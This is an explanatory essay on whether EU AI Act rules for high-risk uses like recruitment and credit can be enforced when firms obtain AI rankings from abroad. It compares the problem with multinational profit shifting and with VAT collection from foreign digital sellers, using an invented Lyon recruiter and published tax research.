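# Can rules on using AI in decisions be enforced when the decision is made abroad?

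## Rules on using AI and the ways a decision can be made abroad

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) regulate how companies build AI systems, how people and organisations use them, or both. A law on building might require a company to test a new model for dangerous abilities before release. A law on use, or use-based rule, imposes duties on the use of AI for certain purposes, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, regardless of who built the system or how.

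Use-based rules protect people in a particular place, but the AI can run elsewhere. A French recruiter can send applications to a server, a contractor or a sister company in another country and get back a ranked list of names. That list is an output, meaning anything an AI system produces, such as a score, ranking, recommendation, text or decision. Output laundering means passing an AI output through a foreign place, firm or person so that the rule on its use seems not to apply. Many firms send the same work abroad for ordinary reasons, such as cheaper servers or a better vendor, and an outsider may be unable to tell this from laundering.

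### Building a model and using one

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains both sorts of rule. The European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. General-purpose models are large models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, that can do many different tasks.

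The makers of those models have duties that cover how they build them, and the EU's Code of Practice spells these out. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a company that follows the Code has to say who inside it oversees systemic risk, who owns that risk, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance. It also has to give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a model maker that breaks the Act's rules up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to its *Article 101* page. These duties and fines apply whatever a customer later asks the model to do.

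The other approach classifies a tool by what it is used for, as in recruitment. The worked examples on the European Commission's *Employment* page treat a tool that scores CVs and names a "top 5" as high-risk, one that schedules interviews as exempt, and one that checks job advertisements for discriminatory wording as outside the recruitment category. All three could run on the same underlying model. For credit, the Commission's *Essential Services* examples likewise treat a system that turns a person's income and payment history into a score for a mortgage decision as high-risk, but not one that only values the house offered as security.

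Few companies build the largest models, so an authority enforcing rules on those models can list them. A use-based rule may cover any employer or lender, and the authority first has to learn that a particular one used AI for a purpose the rule covers. When the AI runs in another country, the use that triggers the rule happens there too.

### Who has duties, and how large the fines are

The Act gives most of its duties to providers and deployers, and *Article 2* uses these two roles to set out whom the law covers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes. One firm can be both, such as a recruiter that builds a ranking tool and then ranks applicants with it.

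*Article 2* does not specify how closely a firm must direct an outside developer before it "has an AI system developed" and becomes the provider itself, and *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) identifies this as a point that needs careful analysis. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines an importer as someone in the Union who places on the market an AI system bearing a foreign firm's name or trademark. This role does not seem to fit a firm that brings in only scores, because it has imported no system.

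The strictest rules short of a ban apply to high-risk systems. These are AI systems for a listed sensitive purpose, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and AI systems that serve as safety components in regulated products. The provider must use training data that meets quality criteria, write technical documentation that an authority can check, and run a quality-management system. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and have competent people oversee the system.

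*Chapter XII* of the Act sets three ceilings for fines, each of them an amount in euros or a share of worldwide annual turnover:

| Breach | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| Banned practices | €35 million or 7% |
| Duties of providers, deployers and some others, including transparency duties | €15 million or 3% |
| Wrong or misleading answers to an authority | €7.5 million or 1% |

The higher figure of the pair is the maximum fine for a large company, and the lower one is the maximum for a small or medium-sized firm. The 2026 amendment extended the lower maximum to slightly larger firms, which the EU calls small mid-caps, except for banned practices. The authority setting a fine must consider, among other things, whether the breach was intentional, what the firm gained from it and whether the firm reported it.

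### What applies now

The duties for recruitment and credit systems do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reasons are delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. According to the European Parliament briefing, by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one standard, on quality management. Guidance is also unfinished. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May, and in November it was still collecting comments on a draft form that certain deployers will have to use to assess effects on fundamental rights (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

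Other parts of the Act are live. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives these dates:

| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-made content by generative systems already on the market before August 2026 |
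| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The transparency duties include telling people that they are talking to a machine and marking AI-made images, sound and text. They would do little for a job applicant ranked by a hidden system. EU data protection law applies to that applicant's file regardless of when the AI Act's rules take effect.

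A grace period also affects any example set after 2027. A high-risk system that was on the EU market or in service before the new date is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Under the amendment's preamble, the grace period applies by type and model, so if one unit was lawfully on the EU market in time, the provider can keep selling identical ones. A system that has only ever run abroad has no such unit, so on a plain reading the grace period does not cover it when a French firm starts using its results.

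As of December 2026, no authority has been able to enforce the Act's high-risk duties against a recruiter or lender, at home or abroad, so evidence of how firms will respond has to come from other fields. The longest record of companies moving something across a border to escape a rule at home is in tax. Multinational groups practise profit shifting, which means booking profit in a low-tax country when the activity that earned it took place elsewhere.

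### An invented recruiter in Lyon

This example is invented and set in 2028. A recruitment firm in Lyon handles 100,000 applicants a year for employers in and around the city, who hire the people it picks. An AI system ranks the applicants for each vacancy, and the firm's recruiters mostly read the top of the list. Every AI system in the example is new in 2028, so the grace period does not apply.

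The firm has 80 staff and a turnover of €20 million, so it counts as medium-sized under EU rules. The most it can be fined for breaking a deployer's duties is therefore 3% of turnover, or €600,000, rather than €15 million. That is €6 for each of one year's applicants. A foreign vendor with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million for the same class of breach, though an authority might be unable to collect it.

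An inspection is easy to begin when everything happens in Lyon, because the firm is both provider and deployer, and the model, the documentation and the people who use the ranking are at one address. Four arrangements move parts of this abroad.

| Arrangement | Machine | Who uses the AI | Apparent author of the ranking | Who decides | Applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in Lyon | Lyon | Lyon firm | Lyon firm's AI | Lyon firm | France |
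| A: own model on foreign servers | Abroad | Lyon firm | Lyon firm's AI | Lyon firm | France |
| B: scores from an independent foreign vendor | Abroad | Vendor | Vendor's AI | Lyon firm | France |
| C: shortlists from a foreign firm that calls its work human | Abroad | Foreign firm | Foreign firm's staff | Lyon firm | France |
| D: foreign parent company makes the hiring decisions | Abroad | Parent | Parent's managers | Parent | France |

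In every row, both the applicant and the job are in France. *Article 2* lists affected persons in the Union among those to whom the Act applies, so the Act applies equally to a person turned down in Lyon under all four arrangements. The arrangements differ in how much an inspector can see from Lyon and whom the inspector can hold to account.

**Arrangement A** changes only where the machine is. The Lyon firm still chooses the system, feeds it applications and acts on the ranking, so it still uses the system under its own authority. *Article 2* covers deployers established in the Union, wherever their servers are. An inspector's work becomes slightly harder because the logs and the model are in another country and the firm's own staff have to fetch them.

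**Arrangement B** changes who uses the AI system. The Lyon firm sends the files out and receives a number for each applicant, so it can argue that it bought a service and never ran an AI system. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) uses nearly the same case, an EU company that contracts recruitment work to an operator in a third country, to explain why the Act also covers foreign firms whose output is used in the Union. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) gives similar examples of a recruitment ranking made in Johannesburg for an EU employer and a risk score made in Lagos for an EU lender.

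In its credit examples, the European Commission counts a system as high-risk even when the deployer is a credit agency and a separate company, a bank, uses the score to make the decision. This classification leaves open which duties, if any, the bank buying the score has. The technical documentation is held by a vendor that may have no office or assets in France.

In **Arrangement C**, the foreign firm sells shortlists as the work of its recruiters, but an AI makes the rankings and the recruiters sign them off. An inspector in Lyon finds a list of names, an invoice for recruitment services and perhaps a signature. None of these shows that AI was used, so the inspector has to establish that before any argument about the law, and the people who know are abroad. The Lyon firm may not know, either because it never asked or because it asked and received a false answer. An authority would presumably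 treat those cases differently.

If the inspector learns of the AI, the sign-off is a weak defence on the European Commission's reading. The Commission counts a ranking tool as high-risk even where recruiters can override it, because the ranking remains a primary input to their choice. It takes a similar view of background checks where human review is "formally part of the process" but the system's output largely determines who advances. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* adds that human review does not necessarily remove the question of territory, since an output that informs a decision may still count as used.

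*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a paper on ways around the Act, sees more room for dispute, because when a person stands between the AI system and the customer, one can contest whether the output that reaches the EU is the system's at all. Much would depend on how the foreign staff work. A recruiter who reads every file and reorders the list has done human work with some help, which isn't true of one who approves a ranking every minute, though both send the same kind of document to Lyon.

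Under **Arrangement D**, the hiring choice itself is made abroad. The Lyon firm belongs to a foreign group, and its parent company takes the applications, ranks them with AI, chooses whom to hire and sends back the names. Under A, B and C, somebody in Lyon still makes a choice based on an output, which gives an inspector at least one act of use in France to examine. Under D, the group can present the names it sends as an ordinary management decision. The Act's definition of an AI system lists decisions among the system's outputs, but that helps an inspector only if the AI made the choice, or if acting on the parent's choice in Lyon counts as using the ranking behind it.

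D could also expose the group to a larger fine. The EU's definition of a small or medium-sized firm generally counts a subsidiary together with the company that controls it. With a large parent, the Lyon firm would probably lose the lower fine ceiling, which would raise its maximum fine from €600,000 to at least €15 million.

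## How profit shifting works and how large it is

In all four Lyon arrangements, the applicants and the jobs stay in France while some other part of the work goes abroad. Multinational groups have moved profit abroad in a similar way for decades. Governments keep statistics on profits, wages and taxes, so economists can estimate how much profit has moved and how strongly tax rates affect the amount.

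### Moving a patent abroad

A hypothetical group makes medical scanners. Its operating company has its factory, engineers and customers all in one country, which taxes profit at 25%. The company sells €100 million of scanners a year and spends €60 million making and selling them, so it makes a profit of €40 million and pays €10 million in tax.

The group now sets up an affiliate in a country with a 5% tax rate, and the operating company sells that affiliate the patent on the scanner. The operating company then needs a licence to make its own product, for which it pays the affiliate a royalty of 30% of sales. It deducts the royalty from its taxable profit as a business cost.

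| € million a year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to customers | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of making and selling | 60 | 60 |
| Royalty to the affiliate | 0 | 30 |
| Operating company's profit | 40 | 10 |
| Affiliate's profit | 0 | 30 |
| Tax at 25% | 10 | 2.5 |
| Tax at 5% | 0 | 1.5 |
| Total tax | 10 | 4 |

The group earns €40 million in both columns, but it saves €6 million a year in tax, which is the 20-point gap between the tax rates multiplied by the €30 million royalty. The engineers, the factory and the customers stay where they were, and the affiliate may need little more than an address and a director.

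To move the patent, the operating company has to charge for it and pay tax on what it receives. At a price of €20 million, this one-time tax would be at most €5 million, while the scheme saves €6 million every year. A lower price reduces the tax, so a group has reason to sell a patent early, before outsiders can tell how much it will earn.

Gidron, Wier and Zucman, in *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*, describe two other ways to shift profits. Companies in the same group can trade goods and services with each other at skewed prices, or a company in a high-tax country can borrow from one in a low-tax country and deduct the interest.

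### Why the price is hard to challenge

The royalty is a transfer price, a price that one part of a company group charges another. Tax authorities test such prices against the arm's length principle, under which related companies should charge each other what unrelated companies would have agreed.

An inspector can look up the market price of a tonne of copper, but nobody else sells a licence for this scanner. Licences for other patents are a weak comparison because they cover other products, and this patent earns a lot because nothing else does the same job. If the group has a consultant's valuation supporting 30% and the inspector thinks 15% is right, the inspector has to defend 15% with the same poor evidence.

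Gidron and colleagues write that the arm's-length principle is often not well defined for deals of this kind, and that tax agencies lack the capacity to enforce it in general. The economist Nadine Riedel told the Tax Foundation, a US think tank, that intellectual property has no arm's-length prices and that firms with a lot of it tend to shift more profit.

Even a successful challenge may recover little. If the inspector gets the royalty reduced from 30% to 25%, the operating company's country recovers €1.25 million of the €7.5 million it was losing each year. Disputing the price also leaves the sale of the patent unchallenged, whereas general anti-avoidance rules let an authority question the arrangement itself.

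### How far a firm will go

At a royalty of 40%, the operating company would have no taxable profit left and the group's tax bill would fall to €2 million. Hines and Rice (1994) gave the standard explanation of why a group stops short of that in *Fiscal Paradise*, a study of American companies in tax havens. They assumed that each additional euro shifted costs more to disguise than the one before, including the cost of advisers, paperwork, awkward internal structures and the risk of a penalty.

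Hines and Rice wrote their model for a group with many affiliates and took the cost of disguise out of taxable profit. A simplified version with two countries keeps the logic:

Net gain = (t − h) × S − (a ÷ 2) × S² ÷ P

- P is the profit the firm really earns in the high-tax country.
- S is the profit it moves to the low-tax country.
- t and h are the tax rates in the high-tax and the low-tax country.
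- a measures how costly disguise is.

The first half of the right-hand side is the tax saved, and the second half is the cost of disguise. The cost depends on S relative to P, because €5 million is harder to hide in a company that earns €10 million than in one that earns €500 million. One more euro moved saves t − h in tax and adds a × S ÷ P in cost. The firm keeps moving profit until the two are equal, which gives the share of profit it shifts:

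S ÷ P = (t − h) ÷ a

With a tax gap of 20 points and a = 1.25, the firm moves 16% of its profit. For the scanner group that would be €6.4 million, far less than the €30 million in the table. The group would move €30 million only if a were about 0.27, so the example describes a firm that can disguise the shift at very low cost. A patent with no comparable market price could make the cost that low.

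In this model, a government can reduce shifting by narrowing the tax gap, as the global minimum tax tries to do, or by making shifting more expensive to disguise. Results on the second approach are discouraging so far. Gidron and colleagues cite a small literature on stricter enforcement of transfer prices, where the main effect seems to be more work for tax professionals.

The assumption that the cost of shifting profit rises steadily with the amount shifted may fit some routes badly. Once the scanner group has paid for a valuation and the tax authority has accepted a 30% royalty, the group can double its sales and shift twice as much profit without having to justify the royalty again. If most of the cost is fixed in this way, small firms will shift nothing and large ones will shift a great deal.

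### How strongly reported profit responds to tax

Economists usually measure the response as a semi-elasticity, the percentage by which a company's reported profit changes when the tax gap it can exploit changes by one percentage point. In *Multinationals’ Profit Response to Tax Differentials*, Heckemeyer and Overesch pooled 238 estimates from 25 studies and arrived at 0.82. Their 2017 journal version, which covers 27 studies, again gives about 0.8. At that rate, a subsidiary with $1 million of profit would report about $80,000 more if its country cut the tax rate from 35% to 25%. In the two-country model the semi-elasticity is 1 ÷ a, so 0.8 corresponds to a = 1.25, the value used above.

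A later meta-analysis by Beer, de Mooij and Liu, with nearly twice as many estimates, finds that reported profit falls by about 1% for each percentage point of tax. World Commerce Review's *Balancing profit shifting and investment* summarises the two results as a fall of a little over 1%.

The 238 estimates behind this agreement vary widely, from −5.91 to 24.30, with an average of 1.55. Heckemeyer and Overesch reach 0.82 only after adjusting for how each study was done. They predict that a study with all the weaknesses they identified would report a semi-elasticity of about 4.1. The largest adjustment, about 2 points, is for studies that use country totals instead of data on individual subsidiaries.

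Heckemeyer and Overesch also attribute 72% of the tax response to prices and royalties and 28% to debt. The two can be separated because loans inside a group change a subsidiary's profit after interest but not its earnings before interest, so any tax response in earnings before interest has to come from prices and royalties. Heckemeyer and Overesch call the split approximate, and it relies on a ratio from the accounts of the large American firms in the S&P 500 index. If it is roughly right, most of the response comes through the prices that inspectors find hardest to check.

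### How much profit moves in total

Many firm-level studies draw on databases of published company accounts, which miss most of what happens in havens. Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman (2022), in *The Missing Profits of Nations*, checked Orbis, one of the main databases, and could trace only 17% of multinationals' worldwide profits to particular subsidiaries. Apple earned €55.3 billion in 2016, but the subsidiaries that Orbis covers accounted for only €2.0 billion.

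Tørsløv and colleagues used national statistics on the wages and profits of foreign-owned firms in each country to compare how much profit foreign and local firms make for each euro of wages. In most high-tax countries, foreign firms are slightly less profitable than local ones. In Ireland in 2015, foreign firms reported €8 of profit for every euro of wages, against about €0.68 for local firms. The researchers assume that foreign firms would also have earned €0.68 without profit shifting, and count the remaining €7.30 or so as shifted profit.

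Adding up the havens gives $616 billion for 2015, or 36% of all the profit that multinationals made outside their home countries. The obvious worry is that foreign firms in Ireland may really be more profitable than Irish ones, since they may be larger, own more machinery or sit in different industries. Tørsløv and colleagues therefore changed their assumptions one at a time and then all together:

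| Change to the method | Profit shifted in 2015 |
|---|---|
| None | $616 billion |
| Assume foreign firms are much more profitable than local ones anyway | $506 billion |
| Allow for differences in machinery and buildings | $586 billion |
| Take the havens' own statistics at face value | $507 billion |
| All three together | $369 billion |

The last figure is 22% of foreign profits. Assumptions that favor a higher estimate give 43%. In a check using separate data, unusually large payments to havens for things such as royalties, management services and interest came to $646 billion. The two methods give similar totals but differ more for some countries. Luxembourg, for instance, receives $47 billion by one method and $88 billion by the other.

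Gidron and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the original study, have extended the series to 2023.

| | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit shifted to havens | $616 billion | $1,038 billion |
| Share of foreign profits | 36% | 34% |
| Tax lost, as a share of corporate tax receipts worldwide | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| The same for the United States | 14% | 7% |
| The same for the United Kingdom | 18% | 23% |

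The dollar amount rose because multinationals' foreign profits grew by 80%. The share that went to havens rose by 0.7 percentage points a year before 2015 and fell by 0.3 points a year afterwards. In 2015 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, launched a project to tighten the rules on profit shifting. At the end of 2017 the United States cut its corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% and added its own measures against shifting.

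Gidron and colleagues take the change in trend as a sign that these efforts had some effect, but stress that they have not shown causation. Their breakdown by home country is stronger evidence for an effect of the American reform than of the OECD project. The share of foreign profits that US firms shifted fell from more than half in 2018 to 41% in 2023. For firms based elsewhere, it rose from 27% to 31%, although most high-tax countries were applying the OECD measures. The American reform lowered the reward for shifting and tightened the rules at the same time, so the figures can't separate the two effects. As the model predicts, countries that cut their tax rates lost, on average, a smaller share of revenue to shifting, while Britain, which raised its rate by five points, lost a larger share.

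### The double-counting dispute

Blouin and Robinson (2020) argue in *Double counting accounting* that some of the best-known estimates of profit shifting are far too high because they count the same profit more than once. In their example, an American parent owns a Dutch company that earns $45, which in turn owns a German company that earns $280. The US government's survey of American multinationals requires the Dutch company to report its share of the German profit as well as its own. Adding up the survey's net income column therefore gives $325 in the Netherlands and $280 in Germany, or $605 in all, although the two companies earned $325 between them.

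Double counting inflates haven profits in particular, because holding companies that own other companies are often based in havens. Blouin and Robinson calculate that 67% of the net income that US firms' foreign affiliates reported for 2016 appeared in the data more than once. The economist Kimberly Clausing had estimated that profit shifting cost the United States 30 to 45% of its corporate tax revenue in 2012. After removing the duplicates from her estimate, Blouin and Robinson put the loss at 4 to 8%.

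Tørsløv and colleagues reply that their study does not use the net income column. They use a measure from the same survey that leaves out income from owning other companies, and similar measures from other countries. Blouin and Robinson had already commented on that measure, criticizing it much more mildly than the net income column. They prefer their own correction and show that the two can differ for a single country by as much as 425%, as in the Netherlands in one recent year. For all countries together, however, they find the two very similar.

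Another of their objections does apply to the 36% estimate. They warn against comparing American figures on investment abroad with other countries' figures on investment coming in, and treating the difference as missing profit. Tørsløv and colleagues use this kind of comparison to adjust the havens' figures upwards, arguing that some havens leave whole sectors out of their statistics. Dropping the adjustment lowers the global estimate by 18%, to the $507 billion in the table above. The dispute therefore seems to put about that share of the global estimate in doubt, compared with most of Clausing's.

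Blouin and Robinson's warning applies beyond American data. In a statement for a 2023 US Senate hearing, they wrote that accounting standards affect any source used to measure multinationals' income by country. In a later version of their paper, retitled *Accounting for the Profits of Multinational Enterprises*, they add that the same errors bias estimates of how sensitive profit is to tax. This may partly explain why studies of country totals find such large responses.

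Other researchers now correct for double counting. *Did the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act Reduce Profit Shifting by US Multinational Companies* (2025) deals with it in each of its data sources, and Tax Justice Network's *The 500 billion dollar decision for the world* (2026) adjusts for dividends that multinational groups counted twice in their earlier country-by-country reports.

### Paper profit and real activity

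Low taxes can attract factories and staff as well as accounting entries, and the difference matters for rules on AI. The Lyon recruiter wants to keep its clients and applicants in France. If it can escape a rule by sending files to a server abroad, this resembles the scanner group's patent sale. If it would have to move its recruiters and offices abroad, avoiding the rule would cost much more.

Heckemeyer and Overesch's results allow a rough split between profit moved on paper and profit that comes with real investment. Studies that hold the size of a subsidiary's real business constant measure only the paper response, and their pooled estimate is the 0.82 given above. Studies that do not hold it constant report a semi-elasticity 0.57 higher. Together, these estimates imply that a one-point change in the tax gap moves reported profit by about 1.4%, with roughly three-fifths of that on paper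 and two-fifths from real investment. Given the statistical uncertainty around the 0.57, the real share could be anywhere from about a sixth to about a half.

The estimate also depends on which kind of real activity a study holds constant. Controlling for a subsidiary's capital lowers the estimate by about as much as the full adjustment does, while controlling for its payroll barely changes it. Companies may therefore move capital to low-tax countries more readily than jobs, although the payroll result is imprecise.

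In tax havens, a much larger share of profit exists only on paper. Tørsløv and colleagues calculate that differences in machinery and buildings explain at most 10% of foreign firms' extra profit there. In Ireland, local firms earn 68 cents of profit for each euro of wages, while foreign firms earn €8. They estimate that local firms would earn only about €1 if they had as much capital per worker as the foreign firms. Research does not explain the gap either, since only 8% of the research staff in US firms' foreign affiliates worked in havens in 2014.

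These results are consistent because Heckemeyer and Overesch's studies cover ordinary tax differences between countries where firms really operate, such as Germany and Poland, while Tørsløv and colleagues look only at havens. A firm considers tax when choosing where to build a factory, but it can report profit in Bermuda without having a factory there.

Shifting profits on paper can still affect real investment at home. *Domestic Benefits from Foreign Tax Havens*, Michel's defence of havens, cites a study by Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato of a 2006 change to a US tax exemption for income from American territories. The change raised taxes on firms that had used the exemption, and they cut investment both abroad and in the United States, with measurable effects on American workers. Michel also cites a 2004 paper by Desai, Foley and Hines, which found that firms that open haven operations expand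 in nearby higher-tax countries. A government that stops firms from shifting profits on paper may therefore lose some of the factories and jobs that the tax savings had made worthwhile.

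## Whether moving a model is like moving a profit

The scanner group's patent and the Lyon recruiter's computing can both move abroad while the real business stays at home. The legal effects differ because corporate tax applies to profit, which has no natural location, while a use-based rule applies to a decision about a person, who lives in a particular place.

Value added tax (VAT), which Australia calls goods and services tax (GST), comes closer to the recruiter's case. It is a tax on consumption that the seller adds to the price and pays to the government. When someone in Lyon subscribes to a foreign streaming service, the seller owes French VAT wherever its offices and servers are.

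| | Corporate tax on shifted profit | VAT on a digital service from abroad | Use-based rule on an AI output from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the law applies to | Profit | A sale to a customer at home | A decision about a person at home |
| What moves | An entry in the accounts | The seller and its servers | The model, the vendor or (in arrangement D) the decision |
| Does the duty move too? | Yes, if the price survives a challenge | No | Apparently not under A and B; open to dispute under C and D |
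| Cost of moving | A valuation, tax on the sale, an affiliate | Low | Low |
| Who keeps records | Both companies, in accounts that must balance | The seller, and the bank that handles the payment | Whoever runs the model |
| What an inspector at home sees | The local company's accounts | Payments to the seller | A list of names and an invoice |

### What moving costs

The scanner group had to pay for a valuation, run an affiliate and pay up to €5 million in tax on the sale of the patent, but the Lyon firm can rent a server in another country within a day. It could also have a contractor do the ranking, and the contractor wouldn't need an account with a large AI company. Some developers publish their models' weights (the numbers that training produces), and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run these models. The best of them are only months behind the best closed models, and ranking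 job applications probably requires a much less capable model than either.

A downloaded model also leaves an authority with one fewer source of evidence. The company behind a closed model receives every request and may keep a log that an authority could ask for. When a contractor runs a downloaded model on its own machines, only the contractor has a record.

The Lyon firm would face larger obstacles than the cost of computing. EU data protection law limits the transfer of personal data to countries outside the Union, so the firm would need contracts and safeguards for 100,000 applications a year, or would have to break a second law. It would also hand the core of its business to a contractor it couldn't easily supervise. Large AI companies may find it easier to move. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, warn that even a tax on electricity or water could prompt them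 to move their computing to a cheaper jurisdiction.

### Taxes charged where the customer is

The EU has charged VAT on digital services at the customer's location since 2003 for sellers outside the Union, and since 2015 for sellers in another member state, according to the European Court of Auditors' *E-commerce* (2019). An IMF note describes the usual method, in which the foreign seller registers in the customer's country, charges VAT there and pays it to that country's tax authority. The note also records a worry that domestic firms would move offshore to get the VAT advantage that foreign sellers had in countries that didn't make them pay.

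The AI Act treats a ranking of a Lyon applicant in much the same way, because it covers foreign firms whose output is used in the Union. Under both laws, a firm that moves its servers keeps its duty but becomes harder to police, whereas a successful move under corporate tax changes which country is owed the money. The record of foreign sellers paying VAT is therefore a better guide to arrangements A, B and C than the record of profit shifting. Arrangement D is closer to the patent sale, because the group moves the decision itself.

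Luxembourg is an example of what happens when a tax stops depending on the seller's location. Before 2015, a company selling digital services from one EU member state to consumers in another charged its own country's VAT rate, and Luxembourg's was the lowest. De Simone and Olbert (2022), in *How do multinational companies respond to destination-based taxes*, found that multinationals reported disproportionately high digital sales there under the old rule. After the rule changed, Luxembourg lost over 60% of its e-commerce VAT, according to Asquith (2017), in *Luxembourg loses 60% of e-commerce VAT*, an article on the website of the tax software company Avalara. Luxembourg would have lost much of that revenue even if no firm had changed its behaviour, because the tax on a German subscriber, for example, now went to Germany. The size of the fall still gives an idea of how much tax had depended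 on where sellers chose to set up.

The comparison is imperfect because these VAT rules concern consumers and the Lyon firm is a business. When a foreign firm sells a service to a business, EU law usually makes the buyer report the VAT. The AI Act's duties on deployers similarly fall on the party within the authority's reach. But a business buyer can usually deduct the VAT it reports, so it has little reason to hide the purchase, while a recruiter that admits to using a high-risk system takes on costs.

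### How well foreign sellers pay

Non-EU sellers of services declared €3.2 billion of VAT through the EU's online scheme in 2025, up from €2.8 billion the year before, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *VAT on e-commerce*. When the European Court of Auditors reported on the system in 2019, authorities did very little to make such sellers pay. Member states had no enforcement powers outside their own territory, and the system relied on sellers being willing to register. The Court called audits of non-EU sellers "nearly non-existent" and found weak checks in nearly 80% of the non-EU registrations it reviewed. None of the 20 tax authorities that answered its survey had applied the OECD's convention on mutual help in tax matters to e-commerce.

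These figures can't give a compliance rate, because nobody knew how much was owed. The auditors asked the same 20 authorities how much revenue they lost to unregistered sellers outside the EU. Seventeen had no estimate and two did not answer. The remaining authority estimated its loss from illegal television broadcasts at €12 million.

The Australian Taxation Office's *GST compliance* (2025) puts GST on imported digital products and services at A$925 million for 2024–25. The ten largest sellers paid 62% of it, and the office describes compliance among large foreign firms as strong. In the same year, the office engaged with just over 200 foreign businesses that its data had flagged, which brought in A$56 million.

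The office then collected card payment records from Australian banks. According to the ATO's *Artificial intelligence for compliance risk management in domestic and cross-border trade*, a speech to an OECD forum in January 2026, officials found 2,800 unregistered foreign businesses that might owe GST, with combined sales of A$2.9 billion, in only four industries: gambling, gaming, adult entertainment and crypto exchange. By comparison, a little over 3,000 foreign businesses are registered across all goods and services, and nine staff manage the whole problem.

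At the standard 10% rate, GST on those sales would be about A$290 million. That is an upper limit for the four industries, since some of the sales may not be taxable, but it leaves out every other industry. The government probably collects most of the GST that foreign sellers owe, even though a large share of the sellers pay nothing.

Missing the small sellers matters less in tax than in rules on AI decisions, because tax aims to raise revenue and a few large companies supply most of it. An applicant wrongly rejected by a small contractor's system is not helped by the good conduct of the ten largest vendors. A recruiter that wants to escape the rule can also choose its vendor from among the small, obscure firms, which in Australia are the ones that tend not to register.

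### What an inspector can see

The Australian office found the 2,800 businesses because a payment leaves a record at a bank. The EU now collects similar records. According to *The use of payment data to fight VAT e-commerce fraud* (2026), a European Commission presentation, payment firms have to report the recipient, date, amount and country of origin of cross-border payments every quarter. The reports omit the payer's identity for data protection reasons. Officials add up the payments to each recipient and check the totals against VAT registers.

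*Early insights and experience of CESOP payment data analysis* (Melasniemi, 2026) describes a Finnish audit of digital services in which tax officials spent more than 18 months asking other countries for information and never received enough. With the payment database, officials can get the same kind of data immediately. Melasniemi also reports that some payment firms submit incomplete or wrong data, which can make a recipient hard to identify.

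Payment data would help much less against output laundering. They might show that a foreign firm receives money from France, but not whether people or a model did the work. Under arrangement A, the only payment may be rent for a server, and under D there may be no separate payment.

A tax inspector also has the advantage of being able to check one company's accounts against another's. The scanner group's royalty is a cost to the operating company and income to the affiliate, so an inspector who finds one entry can look for the other. Each company's own books also have to balance. Faivre and Cen point out that firms already know how to file taxes and governments know how to audit them, whereas many proposals for overseeing AI rely on auditing and measurement techniques that are still immature.

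Unlike a shifted profit, a decision made abroad leaves no matching entry in another set of accounts. The rejected applicant receives an email or hears nothing, and the ranking may exist only in the contractor's files. If the contractor deletes it, the deletion creates no discrepancy in any totals. Tørsløv and colleagues could estimate shifted profit from the figures countries publish on the profits and wages of foreign firms. There are no comparable statistics on how many hiring or lending decisions relied on AI in another country, so nobody could estimate the scale of output laundering in that way.

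Late discovery is also less useful for AI decisions than for taxes. A tax authority that wins its case two years later can reduce the royalty and bill the company for the difference, but if a regulator takes that long to show that a hiring model broke the rules, the job in Lyon will have gone to someone else.

Rules on AI have one enforcement advantage over tax rules, because each decision affects a particular person who may complain. Profit shifting costs every taxpayer a little, so no individual has much reason to pursue it. A rejected applicant has more reason to complain, but usually cannot know that AI was involved.

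### Whether firms would leave

Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, expects AI to defeat regulation as offshore finance has. AI and money can both be moved almost instantly and are hard to find or seize across borders, and investigating either takes cooperation between countries that may be competing for the business. In Nussbaum's example, a firm wants to sell AI-written misinformation to a political party in a neighbouring country before an election. A holding company in Bermuda uses a Brazilian data centre to run an algorithm licensed from an Irish firm, and the profits go to a shell company in Guernsey. Nussbaum also points to shipping, where owners register their vessels in Panama or Liberia to avoid stricter rules. Doing the same with software should be easier, since ships are huge and anyone can track them.

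The seller in the election example has no lawful business to lose in the country it targets, whereas a recruiter has clients there. Shipping is also a less discouraging precedent than it looks, because port authorities inspect visiting foreign-registered ships, so registering in Panama doesn't free a ship from every check where it trades. Nussbaum concedes that large firms have much to lose from irresponsible behaviour, but expects models to become smaller and spread to organisations with less at stake. The quality of downloadable models supports that forecast, but it is unclear whether careless organisations will win much business from employers and banks.

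Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe regulation as a game between governments and companies in their summary of *AI regulation* (2025), an article on competition between governments over AI rules. A government regulates, companies comply or evade, the government steps up enforcement or tolerates the evasion, and companies may eventually leave the market. Companies are more likely to comply when evasion costs more than compliance, or when they fear that a stricter regime will follow. Some firms may also comply while others evade, which leaves people unevenly protected and puts the firms that comply at a disadvantage.

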